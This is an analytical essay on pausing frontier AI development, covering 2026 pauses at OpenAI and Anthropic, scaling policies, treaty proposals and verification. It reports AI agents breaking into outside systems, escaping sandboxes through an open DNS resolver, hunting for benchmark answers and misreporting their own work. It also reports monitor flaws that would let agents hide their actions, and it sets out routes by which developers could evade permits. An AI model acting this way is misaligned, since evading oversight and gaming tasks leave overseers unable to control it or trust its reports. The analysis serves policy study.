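In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work because their models had broken into other people's computers. No law or official required them to stop, and no outsider decided when they could resume.

A useful promise to pause specifies what starts the pause, what work stops, what work may continue, who can end the pause, and what evidence that person needs. A company that never says what work stops can halt one training run, move the chips to another and still claim to have paused. If nobody outside the company has the power to end the pause, the managers waiting for the next model will probably end it. A company that stops all work can't fix the problem that caused the pause, so it needs to consider what work to permit as carefully as what to forbid.

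### The 2023 letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

The letter called for the pause to begin immediately, so it needed no trigger. It made fairly clear that most AI research could continue, especially work on making existing systems safer and easier to understand. The limit on new models was much vaguer. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the computation used to train it, so a rival could not tell whether its own next model would be "more powerful".

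The letter was also vague about how the pause would end. Developers were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. But the letter named no experts and left open whether training could resume if there were no rules after six months. By contrast, the biologists who deferred gene-splicing experiments in 1974 specified two kinds of experiment to defer and called a meeting for early the next year.

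No major developer announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to stop. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, which it later said outperformed GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

Yet no company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 in those six months, so someone who looked only at released products might have thought the industry had complied.

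### Promises to stop

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, three days before the six-month pause proposed in the letter would have ended. The policy answered more of the five questions than the letter had.

Anthropic's policy sorted models into levels of danger and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. The company would test a model during training after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months. If a model showed the abilities of the next level before the safeguards for that level were ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay release until they were. Meanwhile, it could keep selling its less capable models. The policy made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe.

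Anthropic could also rewrite the policy without any outsider's agreement, and it did so in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the new version, 3.0, as a rollback of the commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that a careful developer that stopped alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that stopped would be unable to do safety research on the strongest models.

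This is a reasonable worry about a lone pause, but the new clause would rarely stop anybody. It applies only to a company with a significant lead, so at most one company at a time could have to pause. If three developers adopt it and are two months apart, none has a significant lead and none has to stop, even if all three have dangerous models and each would willingly stop if the others did.

Version 3.0 relies more on public disclosure. Anthropic now issues risk reports and a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which lists public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. A company that misses a roadmap goal may be embarrassed, but it can continue training.

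OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework contains a stronger-sounding promise. The company must halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical for hacking if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

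OpenAI itself writes the standard it must meet to end the halt. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change publicly and judges that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

GPT-6 Astra was the first test of the promise. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, and held back parts of its development and release. On 1 September it confirmed the rating and, in the same post, declared the safeguards good enough for release. Astra was therefore never officially Critical while awaiting safeguards. Still, OpenAI acted on suspicion, which was more cautious than waiting for confirmation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by then OpenAI was also rewriting the framework.

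Other companies promise less. In a December 2025 assessment, Stelling and colleagues gave twelve safety policies overall scores of 8% to 35%. They found that almost none of the policies sets a capability threshold at which the company would pause development.

Written promises were also a poor guide to behaviour. Anthropic had already given up its firm commitment when it paused some of its training in the summer of 2026.

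### The pauses of 2026

The table uses the companies' own accounts where they gave one.

| What stopped | Trigger | Length | Condition for restarting | Did an outsider judge it met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | No outside judge named |
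| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place | No outside judge named |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Four incidents in which its models went beyond hacking tests | Over by 31 August | Testers commit to Anthropic's safety practices | No, though it planned a METR review |
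| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | The same | Several weeks, longer for some | A new classifier, and review by staff for some environments | No, though it planned a METR review |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | An agent in training reached a public chatbot | 11 days, until 1 October | Gap closed, and further attempts to break the system | No outside judge named |
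| OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Open-ended | None published | No |

In its first pause, right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed projects one at a time to decide which could restart, and moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Giving safety work priority avoids a problem with the Sanders and Casar bill, whose pause might block safety work too.

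The cost is hard to judge from outside, and OpenAI mentions "great cost" without giving a figure. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computation to investigate the attack. That estimate excludes engineers' time and the delay to its models.

Anthropic's pause followed three incidents that it disclosed on 30 July and a fourth that UK AISI reported on 4 August. In the first three, an outside tester had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic then asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers should block the internet by default, tell the model what is off limits, and have it try to escape under close supervision before the real test. They should also check that the exercise can be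 solved, because a model facing an impossible task often looks for a way around it.

These are good rules, but they let a developer set conditions for the people who examine it. A developer that disliked a tester could write rules that the tester couldn't afford to follow. Under a permit law, the regulator could write the rules instead.

Anthropic had also run a quieter pause in April, with a better-defined ending. It froze all changes to its training environments (the tasks and scoring rules for reinforcement learning) for about a month. It had been producing these environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. In some runs it had also accidentally trained on the model's step-by-step reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Staff found problems in over 10% of the environments, and each one they fixed had to pass a new review before Anthropic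 could use it in another run.

The freeze didn't catch everything, and Anthropic later found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. The earliest of the incidents identified in July had happened in April, about three months before Anthropic noticed it. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office points out that the company began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and doubts that Anthropic's own systems would ever have found the incidents. Casar is not neutral, since he wants a far stricter law, but the dates come from Anthropic. The company has since conceded that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. A pause triggered by an incident can therefore start months after the incident.

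### The September pause

OpenAI's next pause tested the controls it had built during the first. On 20 September an agent in training had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it tried and failed to query other search engines directly. It guessed that the task came from a known benchmark and looked for the answer in a copy of the benchmark's questions. It also found that it could still reach a DNS resolver, which turns web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

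IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but the monitor did raise an alert after 15 minutes. Staff then took roughly two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If this was a top-priority alert, they missed the 30-minute target in OpenAI's August rules by about two hours.

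OpenAI abandoned that run for good and then extended the pause to its most capable models generally. The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had "performed additional red-teaming", meaning further deliberate attacks on its own system. These conditions were clearer than most restart conditions, but read literally, the red-teaming requirement could be met whatever the attacks found.

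OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research systems, and at first they escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. One flaw they found was in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web uses. OpenAI fixed the problems and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That conclusion does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors could detect.

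So the restart depended heavily on monitoring that outsiders had reason to question. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

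OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Until then, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still on. The company may also have missed some incidents. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the research firm Transluce had evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

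The pause at least led to repairs that OpenAI might otherwise have put off. Eleven days was evidently enough to find serious flaws that its August overhaul had missed, which supports the case for short pauses but also raises concerns about the overhaul.

The pause on GPT-6.1 Astra was different because it concerned a product. OpenAI had been trying to make the model less "lazy", so that it wouldn't give up on difficult tasks. A more persistent model is also more likely to keep going without permission, and this one sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI hasn't published its standard, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came or whether a slightly weaker rival product would have passed. Shelving a release also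 doesn't prevent a company from using the model itself.

### Slowing down together

In July 2026, after the first wave of incidents, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the United States government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI if necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

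This request was more modest than the 2023 one. The employees wanted the ability to slow down later, which is easier to support because it requires no sacrifice now. But many of them were building the models in question, unlike most signers of the 2023 letter.

Some in the industry credited the letter with the August pauses. The timing fits, but the companies may have paused simply because both had just discovered their models attacking third parties. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

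Anthropic similarly distinguishes between a company that puts safety before speed in its own decisions and a process that covers the whole field. It says it wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective" process as soon as possible. The word "lawful" probably refers to competition law. American courts are hostile to agreements between rivals to hold back products, and good intentions are a weak defence. If the heads of five AI companies privately agreed to delay their next models by three months, a customer or a prosecutor could accuse them of forming a cartel. A law that required the delay would largely remove that risk, which is one reason for companies to ask the government to set the pace.

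Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the possibility of a voluntary pause that rival companies would join. OpenAI was so short of computing power at the time that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription. A company with customers waiting gives up less by pausing, because it can serve them with some of the chips the pause frees up, though this doesn't make Altman insincere.

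Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Anthropic and OpenAI committed only to the evaluators, which a company can arrange without anyone else's agreement. No company promised to slow down by a particular amount.

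Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed. He implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta's delay, like the OpenAI and Anthropic pauses, shows that a company can hold back a model without an agreement with its rivals. But each company chose how long to pause, and none has shown that it would wait six months while a competitor took its customers.

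### What builds up during a pause

A common objection to pauses is that they lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when they end. Chip production and research continue during a pause, so developers can then train a much stronger model in one step. Researchers call this unused potential an overhang. Altman used the argument in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* in February 2023, a month before the open letter. He thought that developing powerful AI sooner would probably make later progress slower and safer, because there would be less spare computing power to exploit. OpenAI's heavy spending on data centres is in tension with this argument, because every new chip adds to the overhang.

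The size of the jump is easy to estimate roughly. Suppose the largest training runs would normally use c times as much computation each year, and better algorithms make each operation g times as useful. If both continue to build up during a pause of T years, developers can afterwards train a model with

(c × g)<sup>T</sup>

times as much effective compute as before. Take c = 4 as an illustration and g = 6 from Ho and colleagues' central estimate.

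| Length of pause | Jump if hardware and ideas both build up | Jump if only ideas do |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days (OpenAI in September) | 1.1 times | 1.06 times |
| 6 weeks (the minimum delay to Anthropic's next model) | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months (the 2023 letter) | 4.9 times | 2.4 times |
| 38 months (the gain-of-function pause) | About 23,000 times | About 290 times |

The objection hardly matters for pauses of a few weeks, because developers often make larger jumps between one model and the next than such a pause would cause. It could matter a great deal if a pause lasted several years. Reviewers would have no experience of anything between the last model before the pause and the first one after it, so most of the old tests and safeguards would be useless.

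The figures for long pauses are almost certainly too high, because a pause would also slow the buildup of chips and ideas. Companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train on them, although they would still want many to serve customers. Ideas would come more slowly because researchers who could run only small experiments might overlook improvements that mainly help large training runs.

Supporters of pauses also reply that the jump only returns developers to where they would have been anyway. If AI would have reached a dangerous level in January, and a six-month pause followed by a jump delays this until June, people still gain five months. Whether the delay justifies a more sudden arrival depends on how people use it. Repairing known faults, as OpenAI did in September, is valuable whatever happens next, but waiting may not be, especially if the worst problems appear only in models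 that nobody is allowed to train.

A legislature could reduce the jump by ending a pause gradually. With the numbers above, effective compute normally grows about 1.3-fold a month. If a regulator allowed 1.5-fold growth a month after a six-month pause, developers would take about 11 months to catch up, and reviewers could examine the models developed during that time. But the regulator can only count operations, so it would have to guess how much the algorithms had improved.

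Weaker developers can also catch up during a pause while the leader stands still, and ending the pause gradually wouldn't prevent this. A six-month halt above GPT-4 would have given OpenAI's rivals six months to reach GPT-4's level. More companies would then have started again from roughly the same place, and none would have had a large enough lead to slow down for safety work. The effect is worse when one company pauses alone, since its rivals can overtake it and the frontier barely slows. Anthropic gave essentially this reason for weakening its promise in February. It is a good argument against relying on companies to pause alone, but a rule that stopped every leading developer at the same capability level would hold back the rivals too once they reached it.

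## Other countries, evasion and verification

One objection to pauses is that a country that makes its own AI companies wait may fall behind countries that don't. This is partly a claim about speed, so it can be tested with numbers.

### Would a pause hand over the lead?

Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's index of general ability. The strongest open models in Epoch's data are Chinese, so open-weight models can stand in for foreign rivals, though imperfectly, because some American companies publish weights and some Chinese companies don't.

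Suppose the leaders halt for P months. The followers start L months behind and keep working at a fraction s of their normal pace. When the halt ends, they are ahead by

s·P − L months

If the halt lasts six months and the followers keep their full pace, they finish two months ahead. If they slow to half that pace because the leaders are producing nothing new to copy, they finish a month behind. Followers who could only copy would at best catch up.

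L may be longer than four months. The gap on Epoch's index is 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. In hacking, the ability that worries governments most now, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest, though it acknowledges that its data are imperfect.

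| Gap at the start of a six-month halt | Followers keep their full pace | Followers work at half pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (general ability) | 2 months ahead | 1 month behind |
| 6.5 months (hacking) | Half a month behind | 3.5 months behind |
| 8 months (general gap, doubled) | 2 months behind | 5 months behind |

The followers take the lead in only one of the six cases. The calculation also leaves out the chips and ideas that the leaders would build up during the halt and could use afterwards.

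The evidence moderately favours the half-pace column. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which came within two points of GPT-5, then less than six months old. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 6×10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly an eleventh of its very uncertain figure for GPT-5. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, better algorithms would account for a factor of about 2.3 over that period. Errors in the estimates or clever engineering may explain the remaining factor of five. But followers can also save computation by training on the leaders' answers and by skipping approaches that the leaders have found useless, and they would lose those savings once they caught up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025, whereas one would expect it to narrow if the followers were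 about to overtake. Still, nobody has seen the leaders stop for six months, so this is a guess.

Followers who are four months behind when a pause begins would catch up in four months at full pace, or eight at half pace. A 60-day review, the longest that the American AI Security Act allows, would end well before they caught up at either pace. The open-ended pause that Sanders and Casar propose would probably last longer than eight months.

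One reply from supporters of a longer pause is that restricting other countries' access to chips would slow them too. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's comments of 20 November on China's chip supply. He said China was buying few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can get with a licence, and was "probably many years behind" in making its own. Bessent has an interest in saying that the controls work, and restrictions also give China a reason to build its own supply.

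Another reply is to slow only the riskier work. If the leaders worked at two-thirds of their usual pace for six months while followers continued at full pace, a four-month lead would shrink to two months. The last reply is to make the pause reciprocal, so that it lapses if rivals carry on. Each government would then need a way to tell whether the other side has stopped.

### Ways around a national permit

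Regulators have a similar problem at home, where a developer that wants to avoid a permit has at least five options, some of them legal.

| Route | What a regulator could see | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training abroad | Chip exports, and power use if the host country shares it | Smuggled chips, and customers behind shell companies |
| Splitting a run | Cloud records and heavy traffic between data centres | Pieces that each look like ordinary business |
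| Staying under the compute line | The model, once it is on sale | Nearly everything before that, because nobody has to report |
| Using a model only internally | Chips, electricity and whatever staff report | What the model is doing |
| Releasing the weights | The release itself | Who has copies and how they have altered them |

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which regulates exports, tightened its rules on computing abroad in November 2026. BIS (2026) says the new rule should stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of processing performance (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That is about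 750 Nvidia H100 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

At half their peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than eight years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but they could match the computation used to train Kimi K2.5 in about six months. The limit therefore blocks the largest training runs but still allows models not far behind the frontier.

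The US Commerce Department's interim rule on remote access to GPUs is aimed at foreign companies, so it does little to stop an American developer from going abroad to escape an American permit. The rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-headquartered buyers as long as the exporter reports the shipment, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Commerce would at least know from these reports where the chips went. Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, which would help if Malaysia shared the figures. The simplest remedy is a permit law that covers American companies wherever they train, and any model sold in the United States.

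The rule might not survive in court. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it backed a bill to give itself authority over remote access. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that BIS apparently thought it needed a new statute.

A company can evade a limit that applies to each data centre separately by splitting a training run across several. Suppose a Chinese company wants 3,000 H100s and rents 600 from each of five providers, through five subsidiaries. Each provider sees a customer below the limit. The BIS rule counts "linked data centers" that share work together, and exporters are expected to keep records of who ultimately owns a data centre's customers. But if the owners are well hidden, a provider may not know that its customer's job is part of a larger one, and somebody has to compare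 all five providers' records to find out.

Belfield describes a more technical check, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is busy with an undeclared training run responds late or not at all. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use without learning what it is computing. This works only on chips the auditor knows about, so inspectors would also have to count the chips and check that nobody had tampered with them.

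A developer that trains a model below the compute threshold has no need to hide the training run. Epoch's estimates for several recent Chinese open models lie between 4×10<sup>24</sup> and 6×10<sup>24</sup> operations, below both the European threshold and the one in the American bills. GPT-4 used more compute, 2.1×10<sup>25</sup> operations, but is far weaker than any of them. A regulator could test these models after release, but it would need a trigger other than compute to examine them earlier.

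Internal use is the hardest route to police from outside. Electricity records can show that a data centre is busy, but it is hard to tell from outside whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. Employees know the difference, so a law could protect and reward those who report a secret model, though this would work less well if only a handful of people knew about the model. An embedded evaluator with a duty to report to the government would be more reliable, at least at companies that let one in.

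If a foreign developer publishes the weights of a strong model, regulators will notice but can't reverse the release. Other companies could then fine-tune the model without coming near the compute threshold.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

National rules leave most of these gaps open when the developer, the chips and the customers are in different countries. The most detailed plan for closing them comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries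 might last a couple of years before a third overtook them. Their treaty would therefore start with the United States and China and then try to bring in every other country.

The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing, on site |
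| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> | Banned |

The ban would begin at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the one in the FRONTIER Act. All the Chinese models with estimates in Epoch's data would exceed that limit. There is a separate limit on further training because developers had already made between 50 and 100 models above 10<sup>24</sup> operations by mid-2025. Many of these models have published weights, so governments can't stop people from using them but might stop people from improving them much.

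For a medium-sized run, the developer would have to show its training code and data to a new technical body and use only methods from an approved list. The body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. In an emergency, it could tighten the compute limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and each would have a veto.

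Monitoring depends on tracking the chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared site that inspectors could visit. Countries would update their lists every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. They would have to count a broken chip as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

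Sixteen H100s running at full speed can perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, so a single hidden cluster of this size is nearly useless for a forbidden run. Fifty such clusters could finish one in about a month at half speed, if they could train together over ordinary internet connections almost as well as in one building. The treaty would forbid this, but each cluster would use only about as much electricity as a few houses with the heating on, so inspectors would probably need an informer to find it.

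The draft's most unusual feature is that it also restricts research. Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, so without these restrictions the treaty would have to cover ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Governments would therefore ban research that makes general AI models more capable, with exceptions for narrower uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers, and governments would protect whistleblowers and use spies. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. But a new algorithm can fit on a sheet of paper, and its inventor may reveal nothing in an interview.

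If a country broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, they could disrupt the work by "other means at their disposal", which presumably include sabotage and military force. Keeping the chips in a few known places would make them easier to disable.

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions when researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a jointly monitored project to build the technology. They expect this may take decades. The conditions are sensible, but no one can measure them, and because council decisions need consensus, either the United States or China could presumably prolong the halt. A country that expected to lose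 the race once the halt ended would have a reason to do so.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that people would lose benefits from better AI, the United States would give up its lead, companies and financial markets would lose money, and inspections could leak secrets. The risk of leaks is considerable because Chinese inspectors would read American companies' training code, even if they couldn't take copies. Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers, though Scher and colleagues think a few people in control of superintelligence would endanger freedom more.

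They also concede that leaving the chips intact makes it easier to break out of the treaty quickly. A government that expelled inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s would need about 15 days to match the estimated compute used to train GPT-5. Sanctions don't work that fast. Destroying the chips would give other countries much more time to react, but it would also end most present uses of AI.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

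Belfield proposes a milder arrangement, in which an International AI Agency would check whether countries regulate their developers properly. The agency would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. It would also share the benefits of AI with its members, much as the IAEA promotes nuclear power and medicine.

| | MIRI's draft treaty | Belfield's agency |
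|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Stops | Continues under national rules |
| Founders | The United States and China | The United States and its allies |
| What inspectors check | Chips, training runs and research | Compliance with shared safeguards, and later data centres |
| Pressure on countries that refuse | Chip controls, then sanctions or disruption | No imports of advanced chips |
| End | When governments judge superintelligence safe | Permanent |

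The agency would grow in steps out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes would test models and governments would agree on safeguards at AI summits. Inspectors would begin trial visits to data centres only later. Governments would have to do much less at the beginning, but the strongest checks would arrive last, possibly after the models that most need them.

The main incentive to join Belfield's system, access to advanced chips, gets weaker as China makes more of its own. Nuclear history suggests that some countries will stay out anyway. Scher and colleagues note that 191 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs outside it and North Korea left. Belfield's system could tolerate a few such exceptions, since its purpose is to make most frontier training safer, but MIRI's treaty could not, because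 it is based on the assumption that one superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone.

### The nuclear test moratorium

From November 1958 to September 1961, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, with no treaty and no agreed way to check on one another. This is probably the best-known reciprocal pause between rivals.

The nuclear test moratorium began as a gesture to accompany talks in Geneva on a permanent ban. Scientists from both sides had met there in the summer of 1958 and designed a network of more than 160 monitoring stations. Explosions in the air were easy to detect, but small underground ones could look like earthquakes. American scientists soon concluded from new test data that the network would fail to distinguish the two more often than they had thought. In those cases, inspectors would have to visit the site. The United States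 wanted about 20 visits a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union, which regarded inspectors as spies, offered three.

The pause continued during the argument. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound, but promised to give notice before testing again. American laboratories meanwhile carried out a few dozen experiments that released too little nuclear energy for the government to count them as tests. France, which had not agreed to pause, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

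On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and two days later it set off a bomb. More than 50 others followed in about two months, including the largest explosion anyone has ever made. The Soviet Union had clearly prepared the series during the talks. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks.

The United States and the Soviet Union paused nuclear testing for 34 months without verification. The pause ended when one side announced it would resume testing, not because cheating was discovered. Its weakness was that either side could prepare in secret and leave whenever it chose. In 1963 the two sides agreed to a treaty that banned only the tests they could detect from a distance, and they continued to test underground. In 1974 they agreed to cap underground explosions at 150 kilotons.

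An AI pause would be harder to monitor than a nuclear test ban. A nuclear test shakes the ground and may scatter fallout, while a training run uses electricity and produces heat, like any other work in a data centre. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests, which were hard to verify. A similar AI agreement would limit what outsiders can see, such as the construction of very large data centres, and accept that they can't see the rest. Preparations to leave the agreement would also be easier to disguise, because a country could buy chips to serve customers and switch them to training on the day it left.

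### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China are far from a treaty or a moratorium. On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The Chinese government published nearly identical wording the next day, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The main difference was the name for the technology, which the Trump administration now calls "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November.

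Before flying to China in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the part of the talks closest to a permit regime, though neither government has promised to hold back a model that fails. If both governments trusted the same tests, each could more easily believe the other's results.

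Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described the agreement on television, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included it. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards. When asked what those would be, he said they hadn't got into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

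The incident channel is more concrete but unfinished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements don't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Experts also disagree about what should trigger one. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy adviser Paul Triolo suggests an alert when an AI agent gets into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would fit Triolo's description but probably not Chan's.

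Triolo adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. No US federal law requires this yet, though the FRONTIER Act would. The channel would also not help countries outside it, such as Australia, which says that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals.

The agreements contain no limit on training, no count of chips, no inspections and no promise by either country to pause if the other does. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
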